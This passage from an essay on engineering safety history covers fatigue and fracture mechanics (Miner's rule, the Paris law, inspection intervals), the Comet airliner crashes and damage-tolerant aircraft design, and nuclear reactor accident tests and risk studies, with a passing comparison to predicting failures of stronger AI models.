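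Real loads vary, and a rule that now carries the name of the American engineer M. A. Miner offers a way to add them up. Suppose a part would survive N₁ cycles at one stress and N₂ at another. If it undergoes n₁ cycles of the first and n₂ of the second, the rule predicts failure when

n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + … = 1.

A part that could survive a million small loads or 100,000 large ones should therefore break after 500,000 small and 50,000 large ones. Miner published the rule in 1945, but the Swedish engineer Arvid Palmgren had already used it for ball bearings in the 1920s. Schijve (2003) points out in *Fatigue of structures and materials in the 20th century* that Palmgren needed an estimate and made the simplest assumption available. Under the rule, the order of the loads makes no difference, but in later tests, changing only the order changed a part's life by a factor of about three. Engineers around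 the world still use the rule, although Schütz reports that some parts failed after a tenth of their predicted life or less.

Wöhler's work was enough to base useful regulations on. By 1870 the technical regulations of the German railways limited the load on an axle according to its material and diameter, and specified the radius of the curve at the shoulder, which Rankine had not given. So engineers could predict roughly when an axle would break, and write rules to prevent it, more than thirty years before anyone saw a fatigue crack begin.

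But Wöhler could not apply a result from one shape to another. He insisted on separate tests for riveted joints, keyed joints and other shapes, because a sharp notch could change the result greatly. His curves also gave the number of cycles until a whole piece broke, so an inspector could not use them to estimate how long a cracked axle would last. Wöhler knew that cracks could grow slowly, because he had seen barely visible seams in cast-steel axles spread 20 millimetres or more into the metal over several years.

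### Why a crack weakens metal

In 1913 Charles Inglis calculated the stress around an oval hole in a plate. Let σ be the stress far from the hole, a half the hole's length and ρ the radius of its narrow end. For a narrow hole, the greatest stress is about

σ_max = 2σ√(a/ρ).

If a is 10 millimetres and ρ is 0.1 millimetres, the stress at the tip is 20 times the stress elsewhere. The same effect makes a sharp shoulder on an axle dangerous. But the tip of a crack is almost perfectly sharp, so ρ is close to zero and the formula gives an almost infinite stress. Taken literally, the formula means a cracked plate should break under the slightest load.

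In 1920 A. A. Griffith avoided this difficulty by calculating energy instead. A stretched material stores energy, like a spring, and releases some of it when a crack lengthens. Making the new surfaces of the crack takes energy. The crack can run once the release covers the cost, which happens when

σ√a = √(2γE/π),

where γ is the energy needed to create each unit of surface and E is the stiffness of the material. Griffith tested this on cracked glass tubes and spheres by raising the pressure inside them until they broke. The left-hand side averaged 239 in his units, while separate measurements of the glass gave 133 for the right-hand side. Predicting the strength of glass even this closely from its stiffness and surface energy was an "astounding result", according to Paris, in *A Brief History of the Crack Tip Stress Intensity Factor*, though he thinks that Griffith was also lucky.

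For more than twenty years, most engineers thought this theory applied only to brittle materials like glass. Metal deforms permanently around a crack, which uses up energy that Griffith had not counted. After many American tankers and Liberty cargo ships broke during the Second World War, George Irwin, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, and Egon Orowan went back to Griffith's method. Orowan found that deforming the steel took more than a thousand times as much energy as creating the new surface. The explanation was still incomplete in 1953, when a navy captain told a conference that running cracks had something to do with the available energy and none of the experts there answered his request to explain further.

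Irwin found a better way to describe the problem, and published it in 1957. Very close to the tip of any crack that a load pulls open, the stresses form the same pattern. They fall with distance r from the tip in proportion to 1/√r, and only their overall strength differs from one crack to another. Irwin called that strength the stress intensity factor, K. For a crack through the middle of a wide, evenly stretched plate,

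K = σ√(πa),

where a is half the length of the crack. If K reaches a limit that depends on the material, called its fracture toughness, the plate breaks at once.

With K, engineers could apply test results from one structure to another, which Wöhler could not do. A crack with a = 1 millimetre under a stress of 200 megapascals (MPa) has the same K as one with a = 4 millimetres under 100 MPa, so the metal at both tips carries the same stresses. An engineer can therefore break a small strip in a laboratory and use the result for a ship's hull. Nobody has found a comparable quantity that would let developers test a weak AI model and calculate how a stronger one will fail.

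### A formula that three journals refused

In the summer of 1955, Paul Paris, who had just finished a master's degree, took a temporary job at Boeing. The company wanted to be sure its new 707 would not fail as the Comet had. Paris knew nothing about fracture and was afraid to say so. He read about 120 papers in his first weeks, and only Irwin's made sense to him.

A Boeing colleague asked Paris whether the energy method could explain how fatigue cracks grow. Paris thought it could not, because the method dealt with cracks that spread all at once. But when he saw Irwin's equations for the crack tip in 1957, he realised that K must rise and fall with each load, and the size of this swing might determine how far the crack grew. He had no data to prove it then, but by 1959 he had measurements from three independent sources on two aluminium alloys. For each alloy, the growth rate followed the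 swing in K.

The formula that came out of this work is

da/dN = C(ΔK)ᵐ, with ΔK = Δσ√(πa).

The symbols mean:

- a: the length of the crack, measured from its middle to one tip;
- N: the number of load cycles;
- da/dN: how far the crack grows in one cycle;
- Δσ: the stress range, the highest stress in a cycle minus the lowest;
- ΔK: the corresponding range of the stress intensity factor, in MPa√m;
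- C and m: constants that experimenters measure for each material.

Three leading journals rejected the paper. Paris's approach seemed unconventional, according to UW Engineering's *Paris's Law celebrates 60 years* (2021). One understandable doubt was that K assumes the metal springs back when unloaded, whereas the metal at a crack tip deforms permanently. Paris argues that in fatigue the deformed zone is very small, so the elastic stresses around it still control what happens inside. The paper appeared in January 1961 in the University of Washington's *The Trend in Engineering*. Paris had been teaching at the university. Researchers have since cited the paper an estimated 15,000 times.

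The Comet crashes gave Boeing a reason to study how fast cracks grow. Paris developed the formula from Irwin's theory and laboratory measurements rather than from the wreckage, before any 707 had failed from a growing crack.

### Working out when to inspect

Suppose a wide steel plate carries a repeated stress range of 100 MPa, with C = 6.9 × 10⁻¹² and m = 3 for crack growth in metres per cycle. An inspector wants to know how long a crack will take to grow from 1 millimetre to 25 millimetres, the length at which the owner would no longer trust the plate.

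At 1 millimetre,

ΔK = 100 × √(π × 0.001) ≈ 5.6 MPa√m,

and the crack grows by 6.9 × 10⁻¹² × 5.6³, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ metres per cycle. That is roughly a millionth of a millimetre. At 25 millimetres, ΔK is five times as large, so the crack grows 5³, or 125, times as fast.

Because the speed keeps changing, the engineer has to add up the cycles spent at each length. For m = 3, calculus gives

N = 2 / (C × Δσ³ × π^(3/2)) × (1/√a₀ − 1/√a₁),

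where a₀ is the starting length and a₁ the final length, both in metres. With a₀ = 0.001 and a₁ = 0.025, N is about 1.32 million cycles. If the crack is already 5 millimetres long, only about 407,000 cycles remain. The first 4 millimetres of growth therefore take more than two-thirds of the time, and the last 20 take less than a third.

The time left after a crack becomes detectable sets the inspection interval. If inspectors can reliably find a 5-millimetre crack but nothing smaller, they must look at least once every 407,000 cycles. Hillmansen and Smith's *Assessing Fatigue Crack Growth in Railway Axles* reports that railways usually allow about a third of the available time, here about 136,000 cycles, so that inspectors get another chance if they miss the crack the first time. Equipment that could find a 2-millimetre crack would leave about 835,000 cycles and allow an interval roughly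 twice as long. Making the plate able to withstand a 50-millimetre crack instead of a 25-millimetre one would add fewer than 100,000 cycles.

An axle with wheels a metre across turns 136,000 times in about 430 kilometres, so no railway could run its axles at this stress all the time. Most axles spend nearly their whole lives at much lower stresses. Halving the stress makes a crack grow eight times more slowly if m is 3, and about 21 times more slowly with the typical value of 4.4 that Hillmansen and Smith give for axle steel. An engineer who assumed the highest permitted stress at every turn would therefore greatly underestimate an axle's life. For a better estimate, engineers have to measure the loads on a running train, as Wöhler did with his zinc plates.

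Inspection has risks of its own. When Hillmansen and Smith wrote, about one or two axles a year failed in Britain, compared with several hundred rails. Inspectors using ultrasound examine many uncracked axles for every cracked one, which makes it easy to miss a fault. To use some probes, they also have to remove the cover of the axle box, which holds the bearing. If they let dirt in or reassemble the box badly, it may fail, and axle boxes already fail more often than axles do. Hillmansen and Smith conclude that this added risk could cancel the safety benefit of the inspection. They would lengthen some inspection intervals, but doubt that British railways would agree.

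### Where the law breaks down

The Paris law is a curve fitted to measurements, and nobody can yet calculate C and m from a metal's basic physical properties alone. Paris thought that m was 4 for all metals, but later experiments found values from 2 to 20. Schütz objects to calling the equation a law, though he considers it an enormous step forward. The equation leaves out the average stress, which also affects growth. When K approaches the fracture toughness, a crack grows faster than the equation predicts, and then the part breaks.

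A long crack can stop growing if ΔK is below a threshold. For axle steels, the threshold is between 3 and 9 MPa√m. The 1-millimetre crack in the example started at a ΔK of 5.6 MPa√m, so in some steels it would not have grown.

The simple equation can also fail when loads vary. Experiments around 1960 showed that a few unusually heavy loads could make a crack grow much more slowly afterwards than the equation predicts. Wolf Elber found a reason by chance later that decade. After testing an aluminium sheet, he sawed through some of the remaining metal to open up the crack, and noticed that the sheet had become oddly distorted. He realised that the crack had left a strip of stretched metal behind it as it grew. This metal pressed the faces of the crack together even while the sheet was under tension, so part of each load only opened the crack and did not drive it forward.

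The law's most dangerous error concerns short cracks. In 1975 S. Pearson reported that very small surface cracks grew much faster than long ones at about the same ΔK. Other researchers confirmed that they could even grow below the threshold at which long cracks stop. Schijve explains that the zone of deformed metal around such a crack may be as large as the crack, so K no longer describes the conditions at its tip. The boundaries between the metal's crystals can also hold up some small cracks but not others, so their growth rates vary widely. An engineer who applies the law from the start of a crack may therefore greatly overestimate how long a part will last.

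Aircraft designers partly avoid this problem by assuming that a crack is already there. In 1969 an American F-111 military aircraft lost a wing after only about 100 hours of flying, because inspectors had missed a crack-like flaw in the steel. Engineers then applied a high test load to the wings of the remaining aircraft. Any wing that survived could not contain a crack above a certain size, so the engineers could calculate how long a crack of that size would take to become dangerous. In 1974 the US Air Force began requiring manufacturers to assume flaws at every critical point of a new aircraft, and to prove by tests and calculations that it could fly safely with them.

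## How the Comet crashes changed aircraft design

The US Air Force's rule that designers must assume flaws in a new aircraft would have surprised the builders of the first jet airliner, the Comet. Its British manufacturer, de Havilland, believed that a cabin able to survive twice its normal pressure would not fail from fatigue in service. The company tested the cabin more thoroughly than the rules required, and the results seemed to confirm this belief. Then two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in the first four months of 1954, killing 56 people.

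### What de Havilland tested

Jet engines of the 1940s were economical only at high altitude, so the Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners. At that height, the pressure inside the cabin was 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi) higher than the pressure outside, a difference about 50% greater than in other aircraft. The aluminium skin that held this pressure was only 0.7 millimetres thick over most of the cabin. Each flight pressurised and depressurised the cabin once.

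Engineers called the normal pressure difference P. British rules required a cabin to withstand 1⅓P without permanent stretching and 2P without breaking. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), de Havilland designed the cabin for 2½P and tested it to 2P. It built a 26-foot front test section and pressurized it about 30 times to between P and 2P, then 2,000 times to slightly more than P. Passenger flights began in May 1952.

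Around that time, engineers working on military transport aircraft began to worry about fatigue in pressurised cabins. In July 1953 de Havilland therefore resumed testing the same front section to find out how long it would last. The section withstood another 16,000 pressurisations, bringing the total to 18,000, before the skin cracked at the corner of a window. De Havilland wanted a working life of 10,000 flights, and no Comet had yet made more than about 800.

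### Why the result misled

The earlier overload had changed the metal around the windows. Researchers later measured a stress of about 43,000 psi at the edge of a Comet window under normal pressure. De Havilland doubted this figure because it implied a stress of 86,000 psi at twice that pressure. The alloy breaks at about 65,000 psi, yet the test section had survived the doubled pressure.

The explanation is that aluminium stretches before it breaks. At 2P, the metal at the corner stretched permanently and the skin around it took more of the load. When the pressure fell, the surrounding skin sprang back to its original size and squeezed the stretched metal.

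A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The alloy's specification puts the start of permanent stretching at about 45,000 psi. If the corner could carry no more than that, then taking away the pressure would leave a stress of

45,000 − 86,000 = −41,000 psi,

where the minus sign means compression. A normal flight would then add 43,000 psi and bring the corner up to only 2,000. In a new cabin, the stress at the same place would swing between zero and 43,000. The swing is equally large in both cases, but in the overloaded cabin it is nearly all compression, which presses a crack shut and slows its growth. Real metal hardens as it stretches, so the actual benefit was probably smaller. The Comets in service had no such protection, because de Havilland tested finished aircraft only to 1⅓P.

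The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) account *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* treats the overload as the main reason for the section's long life, but the court called it a partial explanation. A stiff wall also closed off the section's open end, close to the windows, and the court could not tell whether this made the skin there stronger or weaker.

De Havilland's chief structural engineer, R. H. T. Harper, told the inquiry he had known that an overload might lengthen the section's life, but thought 18,000 pressurisations left an ample margin. The court found this reasonable by the standards of 1953. But nobody had measured the overload's effect, so Harper could not know how large a margin he needed.

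### Two crashes and fifty modifications

On 10 January 1954 the Comet registered as G-ALYP left Rome for London. Its radio cut out mid-sentence as it climbed through about 27,000 feet, and it fell into the sea off Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights. The airline, British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), stopped its Comet services and set up a committee with de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which certified British aircraft.

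The committee listed everything it thought might have destroyed the aircraft, including vibrating control surfaces, gusts, faulty controls, defective window panels and engine fires. It thought fire was the most likely cause. It also looked at fatigue, but mainly in the wings, because a prototype's wing had just cracked in a test. Its chairman, Charles Abell, thought fatigue in the cabin was much less likely because the load on a cabin changes far less often than the load on a wing. De Havilland's designers still trusted their test of 18,000 pressurisations.

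Engineers then made some fifty modifications, according to a case study from UNC Charlotte. They put steel plates around the engines in case a turbine blade broke off, although no engine of that type had ever lost one. The head of the Air Registration Board wrote that the modifications covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested". None of the changes strengthened the cabin against fatigue, the real cause, because a misleading test had persuaded the committee to leave it out.

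Flights resumed on 23 March, while the Royal Navy was still bringing up wreckage. Sixteen days later a modified Comet, G-ALYY, broke up near Naples after 900 pressurised flights, and all 21 people on board died.

Both aircraft had passed a pressure test at 1⅓P less than two months before they crashed. Like the water test for boilers, this test did not show how soon a crack would become dangerous.

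### The tank at Farnborough

The government gave the investigation to Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough. Both crashes had happened at a similar point in the climb, and the modifications seemed to rule out many other causes. Ten days after the second crash, Hall decided to test a whole cabin for fatigue.

His staff built a tank around the fuselage of another Comet, G-ALYU, with the wings sticking out through the sides. They filled the tank and the cabin with water, then pumped more water into the cabin to raise the pressure. They used water because a cabin full of air could have exploded with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. Jacks bent the wings to imitate gusts. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reports that the machinery could reproduce a three-hour flight in five minutes.

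The tests began early in June, and by 24 June the cabin had failed, according to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*. The skin had split at the corner of an escape hatch after 3,057 pressurisations, 1,231 of them in flight and 1,826 in the tank. Stains from algae in the water showed that the crack had been open for several pressurisations before the cabin failed.

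G-ALYU's failure in the tank did not prove that fatigue had destroyed the other two aircraft. Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, pointed out that G-ALYU had lasted more than twice as long as G-ALYP and three times as long as G-ALYY. If 3,000 flights was a typical life, two failures at around 1,000 seemed improbable. Percy Walker, head of aircraft structures at Farnborough, replied that the lives of nominally identical structures under such high stress could differ by a factor of nine or more. The lives of the three Comets differed by a factor of 3.4. The tank test had also left out vibration and landing loads, so he thought 3,057 pressurisations in the tank might equal only 2,500 real flights.

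The wreckage provided the stronger evidence. Investigators released wooden models of the Comet from a balloon, watched how the pieces fell, and worked out that parts of the cabin might lie further back along the flight path. In August an Italian fishing boat trawled up a piece of the cabin roof from that area, with signs of fatigue beside a bolt hole. Paint from the cabin had also scraped onto the wings in a pattern possible only if the wings were still whole when the cabin burst.

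G-ALYP, which crashed off Elba, lay under 420 to 600 feet of water, where the navy could search with television cameras. By the end of August, the navy had recovered about 70 percent of the structure. G-ALYY, which crashed near Naples, sank in more than 3,000 feet of water, and nobody could raise it. The court therefore gave fatigue as the cause of the Elba crash, but said only that the Naples crash might have had the same cause.

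Eleven weeks passed between the Naples crash and the failure in the tank. Engineers had argued about broken axles for sixty years, but Hall's team already knew that fatigue existed, how to produce it and what it looked like, and they had other Comets to test. They only had to find out where in the aircraft fatigue was acting and how quickly.

### Where the cracks began

In the popular version of the story, the Comets crashed because they had square windows. UNC Charlotte tells it this way, and Brady, a structural engineer, also blames the windows' shape, though he adds that riveting had damaged the skin. In fact the passenger windows were 16.6 inches wide and 14 inches high, with corners rounded to a radius of 3 inches. The known cracks began in these places:

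| Cabin | Pressurisations | Where the crack began |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's front section | 18,000 at failure | A small defect in the skin at a window corner |
| G-ALYP (Elba) | 1,290 at failure | Probably a bolt hole near the corner of an aerial window in the roof |
| G-ALYY (Naples) | 900 at failure | Unknown |
| G-ALYU (tank) | 3,057 at failure | A rivet hole at the corner of an escape hatch |
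| G-ALYR (later tank test) | 5,248 at first visible crack | Rivet holes at the corners of windows and escape hatches |

*Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) describes the G-ALYR test, which found cracks at sixteen window corners. Every crack had started at a rivet hole rather than at the window's edge, where the measured stress was highest. The stress at the outer row of rivets was only about half as great, but it might have tripled locally at the sharp rim of a hole.

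The window corners mattered because the general stress around them was two or three times that in the rest of the cabin. But rounder windows would not have been enough. The University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft* shows a later model with rounded windows that still cracked at its rivet holes in tests. The metallurgist A. J. Murphy told the inquiry that he saw little point in looking for the exact spot where a crack had begun. He thought designers should lower the general stress so that small imperfections from ordinary manufacturing would do no harm. De Havilland did roughly this by thickening the skin and redesigning the windows.

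The point where the crack started offers a test of what engineers can now calculate. In his lecture *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters*, Withey (2019) describes a probable manufacturing defect at the bolt hole on G-ALYP, about 1.5 millimetres long and hidden by the bolt head. He took crack growth rates from the old tank tests, applied the Paris law, and calculated a life of 1,272 flights. The aircraft had made 1,290. The method can't be expected to be this accurate, because identical cabins vary so much in how many flights they last, and Withey knew the answer beforehand. De Havilland could not have made the calculation in 1952, because the Paris law did not yet exist and nobody had measured the stress at the hole or how fast the alloy cracked.

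### How new the concern with fatigue was

Aircraft designers and regulators were already concerned about fatigue before the Comet crashes, so the common claim that the crashes first made it a central concern in aircraft design is too broad. Withey does credit the Comet with prompting much of the later research on fatigue. But British rules of January 1948 already required the chance of a disastrous fatigue failure to be extremely remote. In August of that year, a Martin 2-0-2 airliner lost a wing to fatigue in the United States, and 37 people died. Between 1949 and 1951, as more wings failed early, designers came to accept that wings needed repeated loading tests. At the opening of the Comet inquiry, the government's lawyer cited Nevil Shute's *No Highway*, an earlier novel in which a scientist predicts that metal fatigue will bring down an airliner.

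The claim is much better supported for cabins. Walker wrote in *Pressure-cabin Fatigue* (1956) that interest in the subject had grown considerably since the Comet tests, which suggested that a cabin's life could be more critical than people had supposed. But the Air Registration Board had already proposed in June 1953, before the crashes, that cabins should survive 15,000 loadings at 1¼P. A new, complete Comet cabin would almost certainly have failed that test. However, the British rules did not specify a complete cabin, or rule out one that had been through earlier strength tests, until July 1956.

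The Comet case is mixed evidence that engineers can find failure mechanisms before an accident. They suspected the right mechanism and tested for it before any accident, but they didn't learn what was wrong with the test until two aircraft had crashed.

### From safe life to damage tolerance

De Havilland had designed the Comet for a "safe life". Under this method, engineers test a structure until it fails, divide the result by a factor to allow for variation, and retire or repair structures in service when they reach that age. The factor is hard to choose. Dividing G-ALYU's 3,057 pressurisations by three gives 1,019 flights, but G-ALYY broke up after 900. An engineer who feared that G-ALYU was the strongest of its kind would have to divide by nine, which gives 340 flights, too few for anyone to buy the aircraft.

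Boeing and other manufacturers chose a different method, fail-safe design, for the next jets. If one part breaks, others carry its load, and strips or frames stop a crack before it spreads too far. From 1956, US rules accepted this as an alternative to safe life. The Comet's redesign took until 1958, and the Science Museum's *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks* notes that the Boeing 707 and Douglas DC-8 came to dominate the market.

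Atkinson and his colleagues saw on G-ALYR why such barriers help. Where rivets joined the skin to a frame, a crack that ran into a rivet hole could stop for more than 1,800 pressurisations. Frames held by bolts had no visible effect on cracks, and one crack that had passed such a frame grew from 7 inches to about 12 feet in a single pressurisation. Inspection alone would have given little protection, because about 90 percent of the skin's life had gone by the time a crack was a quarter of an inch long and just visible.

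The US Air Force had meanwhile continued to rely on safe lives. After several B-47 bombers crashed in 1958, it set up a programme to manage the strength of its aircraft throughout their service, as Lincoln recounts in a history of these failures. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) ranks those crashes alongside the Comet's. Its next milestone is the F-111 crash of 1969, which exposed a basic weakness of safe life. Tests on sound wings cannot predict the life of a wing that left the factory with a crack.

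Lincoln writes that the crash of an F-4 fighter in Nevada in January 1973 convinced the Air Force that a fail-safe structure is safe only if inspectors find a broken part before its backup fails too. The same problem occurred in May 1977 on a Boeing 707, the best-known fail-safe airliner. Part of its tail broke off from fatigue as it approached Lusaka in Zambia, killing all six people on board. Boeing had expected the rest of the tail to carry the load after one structural part broke, but it did not hold for long enough.

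Damage tolerance, the approach behind the Air Force's 1974 rule, combines the two older methods. The designer assumes that damage is present and schedules inspections to find it while the remaining structure can still carry the load. In 1978 the FAA made this the standard for new large airliner designs. Manufacturers had to show, by analysis backed by tests, that fatigue, corrosion or accidental damage would not cause a catastrophic failure, and they had to base the inspections on that analysis. They could still use a safe life where damage tolerance was impractical, as with landing gear.

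The calculations hold only if people fly the aircraft as the engineers expect. Lincoln gives the example of the T-38, a jet trainer. The Air Force's training command changed how it used the aircraft without telling the maintenance engineers, so they did not adjust the inspections, and a failure followed.

The first fail-safe and damage-tolerant designs also dealt mainly with one crack at a time. In April 1988 an 18-foot section of cabin tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and a flight attendant died. Glue between the skin panels had failed, which put more load on the rivets, and small cracks had grown at many neighbouring rivet holes. These cracks joined suddenly and ran past the barriers meant to stop a single crack. This was a common-cause failure, since the same weakness had damaged all the holes. In 1998 the FAA began requiring full-scale fatigue tests to show that new designs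 would not develop such widespread cracking within their planned life. Since 2010 it has also required manufacturers of large airliners to set a limit, in flights or hours, beyond which an aircraft may not fly without new evidence that it is sound.

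## How nuclear power tried to learn without accidents

Aircraft designers learned about cracks from a long series of crashes. The builders of nuclear power stations did not think the public would tolerate a similar series of reactor accidents. In 1957, months before the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a large accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at about one in a million per reactor per year. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes the AEC as admitting that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of this probability. Engineers therefore needed to study reactor accidents without waiting for them to happen,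 and they began by deliberately causing some in the Idaho desert.

### Reactors destroyed on purpose

In a reactor, uranium atoms split and release neutrons, which split more atoms. Control rods absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. If the reaction speeds up suddenly, it can produce heat faster than the cooling water can carry it away. In the early 1950s most engineers expected steam bubbles in the water to make this worse. Samuel Untermyer of Argonne National Laboratory thought the bubbles would stop the reaction, because of what he had seen when a control rod accidentally came out of a small reactor in Chicago.

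To find out, he built a reactor called BORAX-I in a hole in the ground. Idaho National Laboratory's *Imagining the Worst* (2024) describes more than 200 experiments over fourteen months, in which his team pulled out control rods and sent scalding water 150 feet into the air. Each time, the reaction stopped before the fuel plates melted. In July 1954 the team decided to push the reactor until it broke. Some people suggested using dynamite to give the visitors something to watch in case the reactor failed to explode. Even after 200 experiments, the team underestimated the explosion, which had the force of three or four sticks of dynamite and threw debris more than 100 feet into the air.

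The result depended on the reactor's period T, the time in which its power grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Until steam or heat slows the reaction, the power after a time t is

P = P₀ × e^(t/T).

Power grows 26-fold in 26 milliseconds when the period is 8 milliseconds, and 22,000-fold in the same time when the period is 2.6 milliseconds, as in the last BORAX-I test. At periods down to about 8 milliseconds, the only damage to SPERT-I, a later Idaho reactor, was slightly bent fuel plates. Somewhere between 8 and 2.6 milliseconds, the surge changed from harmless to explosive. In November 1962 experimenters destroyed a SPERT-I core as part of a series of tests to find that point.

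By then the same mechanism had killed people. In January 1961 a worker at SL-1, a small army reactor on the same Idaho site, lifted the central control rod too far by hand, and the reactor exploded, killing all three men there. BORAX-I had demonstrated the danger more than six years earlier, but it was only after this accident that designers adopted the rule that a reactor must stay shut down even with its most powerful rod fully out.

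Engineers learned more from another experiment that went wrong. In November 1955 Argonne shut off the coolant to a different reactor, EBR-I, to see how it behaved when hot. An assistant misunderstood an instruction and used a slow control rod instead of a fast one to stop the reaction, and part of the core melted. Nobody was hurt. Engineers traced the reactor's instability to fuel rods that bowed inwards as they heated, and a new core with stiffer rods was stable.

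Fuel also keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive. If a pipe breaks and the water escapes, the fuel can melt even though the reactor has shut down correctly. Power stations had emergency pumps to replace the water, but in tests on a small electrically heated model around 1970, the emergency water flowed out through the break without cooling the core. Engineers disagreed about whether the same would happen in a full-sized reactor. The government built LOFT, the Loss of Fluid Test, a working reactor with roughly a sixtieth of the power of a commercial one. Its first test with nuclear fuel, in December 1978, imitated the sudden break of a large pipe, and the fuel stayed cooler than computer models had predicted. The accident at Three Mile Island, less than four months later, began with a small leak instead.

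### Multiplying small probabilities

A typical American nuclear power station keeps its fuel in metal tubes, the tubes in a thick steel vessel, and the vessel in a strong containment building. It has several emergency pumps, and diesel generators to run them if the power lines fail. Engineers call this defence in depth.

Nuclear engineers use two kinds of diagram to calculate how well a plant's safety systems work. An event tree starts with a mishap and branches at each safety system, depending on whether that system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backwards to the broken parts or human mistakes that could cause it. Engineers use the fault trees to calculate the probabilities of the event tree's branches.

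Here is a small event tree with invented numbers:

- The power lines fail once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year.
- Each of two diesel generators fails to start one time in 100.
- If both fail, the crew has a one-in-ten chance of not restoring power before the fuel melts.

If the diesels fail independently, the core melts at a rate of

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001 per year,

or once in a million years. But suppose a tenth of diesel failures have a cause that stops both machines, such as contaminated fuel. The probability that both fail is then

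(0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.00108,

instead of 0.0001, and the core melts about once in 93,000 years. A third diesel would cut the risk a hundredfold if all failures were independent. Here it would cut the risk by only about 7 percent, because contaminated fuel would stop the third machine too. Leveson's objection to voting computer programs was the same.

A common-cause failure occurred in March 1975 at the Browns Ferry power station in Alabama. A worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to insulation, and the fire destroyed cables that many of the emergency cooling systems shared. The crew kept the core covered using pumps that were not part of the emergency system.

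### What the Reactor Safety Study foresaw

In the early 1970s Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, and Saul Levine of the AEC directed a $3 million study of reactor accidents using these diagrams. The *Reactor Safety Study*, published in 1975, estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). The historian Thomas Wellock explains in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* that such figures are realistic only if engineers have enough data and can imagine the important ways an accident might unfold. The 1975 study had little data, but its summary presented the low probabilities with far more confidence than the calculations justified.

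The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation from the AEC, asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead a review. His committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". In January 1979 the NRC disowned the summary and told its staff to use the technique with caution.

Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve had opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped as steam. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Boiling in the reactor pushed up the water level in the pressuriser, a connected tank, so the operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

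The *Reactor Safety Study* had identified small leaks and operator error as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Operators had also seen almost the same sequence in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio power station whose reactor, like Three Mile Island's, was made by Babcock & Wilcox. The level in the pressuriser rose and the operators cut back the pumps, but they found the open valve after about twenty minutes. The reactor was at only 9 percent of full power, so the fuel was in much less danger. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox wrote memos urging the company to warn other operators, but no warning reached Three Mile Island.

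Engineers had predicted this type of accident and seen it happen, but they hadn't taught the control room operators to recognise it. This is Christiano's worry about institutions, though here the company lost track of the question more than it refused to act.

### The shutdown rods at Chernobyl

The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl in Ukraine had shutdown rods that could briefly speed up the reaction. A length of graphite hung below the part of each rod that absorbed neutrons. When a rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water lay below the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there sped up before the absorbing part of the rod arrived. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in, according to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency. Steam bubbles also sped up the reaction in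 this design, the opposite of what Untermyer had found at BORAX-I. The design documents wrongly described the bubbles as slowing the reaction in normal running.

Soviet engineers had already measured the rods' effect while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. According to a letter translated by the website Forgotten Chernobyl, lowering 24 emergency rods at first added 0.03β of reactivity, where β is the fraction of neutrons that emerge after a delay. That is about 3 percent of the amount, 1β, that can send a steadily running reactor out of control in a fraction of a second. The letter also reports that engineers had seen slightly smaller effects at Chernobyl's third and fourth reactors.

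The fourth reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The size of the rod effect depended on how the operators were running the reactor, so a measurement at start-up did not show how large it could become. That night the reactor was at low power with most of its rods withdrawn, and the reactions in its upper and lower halves were almost independent. Operators needed to know how much control the remaining rods gave them, but the computer that calculated this was 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. Three seconds after an operator pressed the shutdown button, alarms signalled a surge in power. Nuclear Engineering International describes two views of what began the surge, either the rods or steam that formed as the flow of cooling water slowed.

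In 1986 the IAEA's safety advisers, relying on information from Soviet scientists, put most of the blame for the Chernobyl accident on the operators. The IAEA says they shifted the emphasis to the faulty design of the control rods and safety systems when they revised their report in the early 1990s. Engineers altered the rods in the other reactors of the same type after the accident, but they could have done so when they first measured the rods' effect on reactivity.

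### A flood at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The reactors shut down and the diesel generators started, as planned. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded most of the generators, the switchgear that distributed their power, and some of the backup batteries. Only one of the site's thirteen generators kept supplying power, and the cores of three reactors melted.

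The invented event tree shows why extra generators helped so little. If a flood stops all of them and keeps the crew from restoring power once in 1,000 years, the core melts at least that often, which is a thousand times the rate found by multiplying the chances of the separate failures. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami at the site could reach 15.7 metres. It doubted the assumptions behind the figure and asked for more research instead of building defences.

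### Predicted and actual meltdowns

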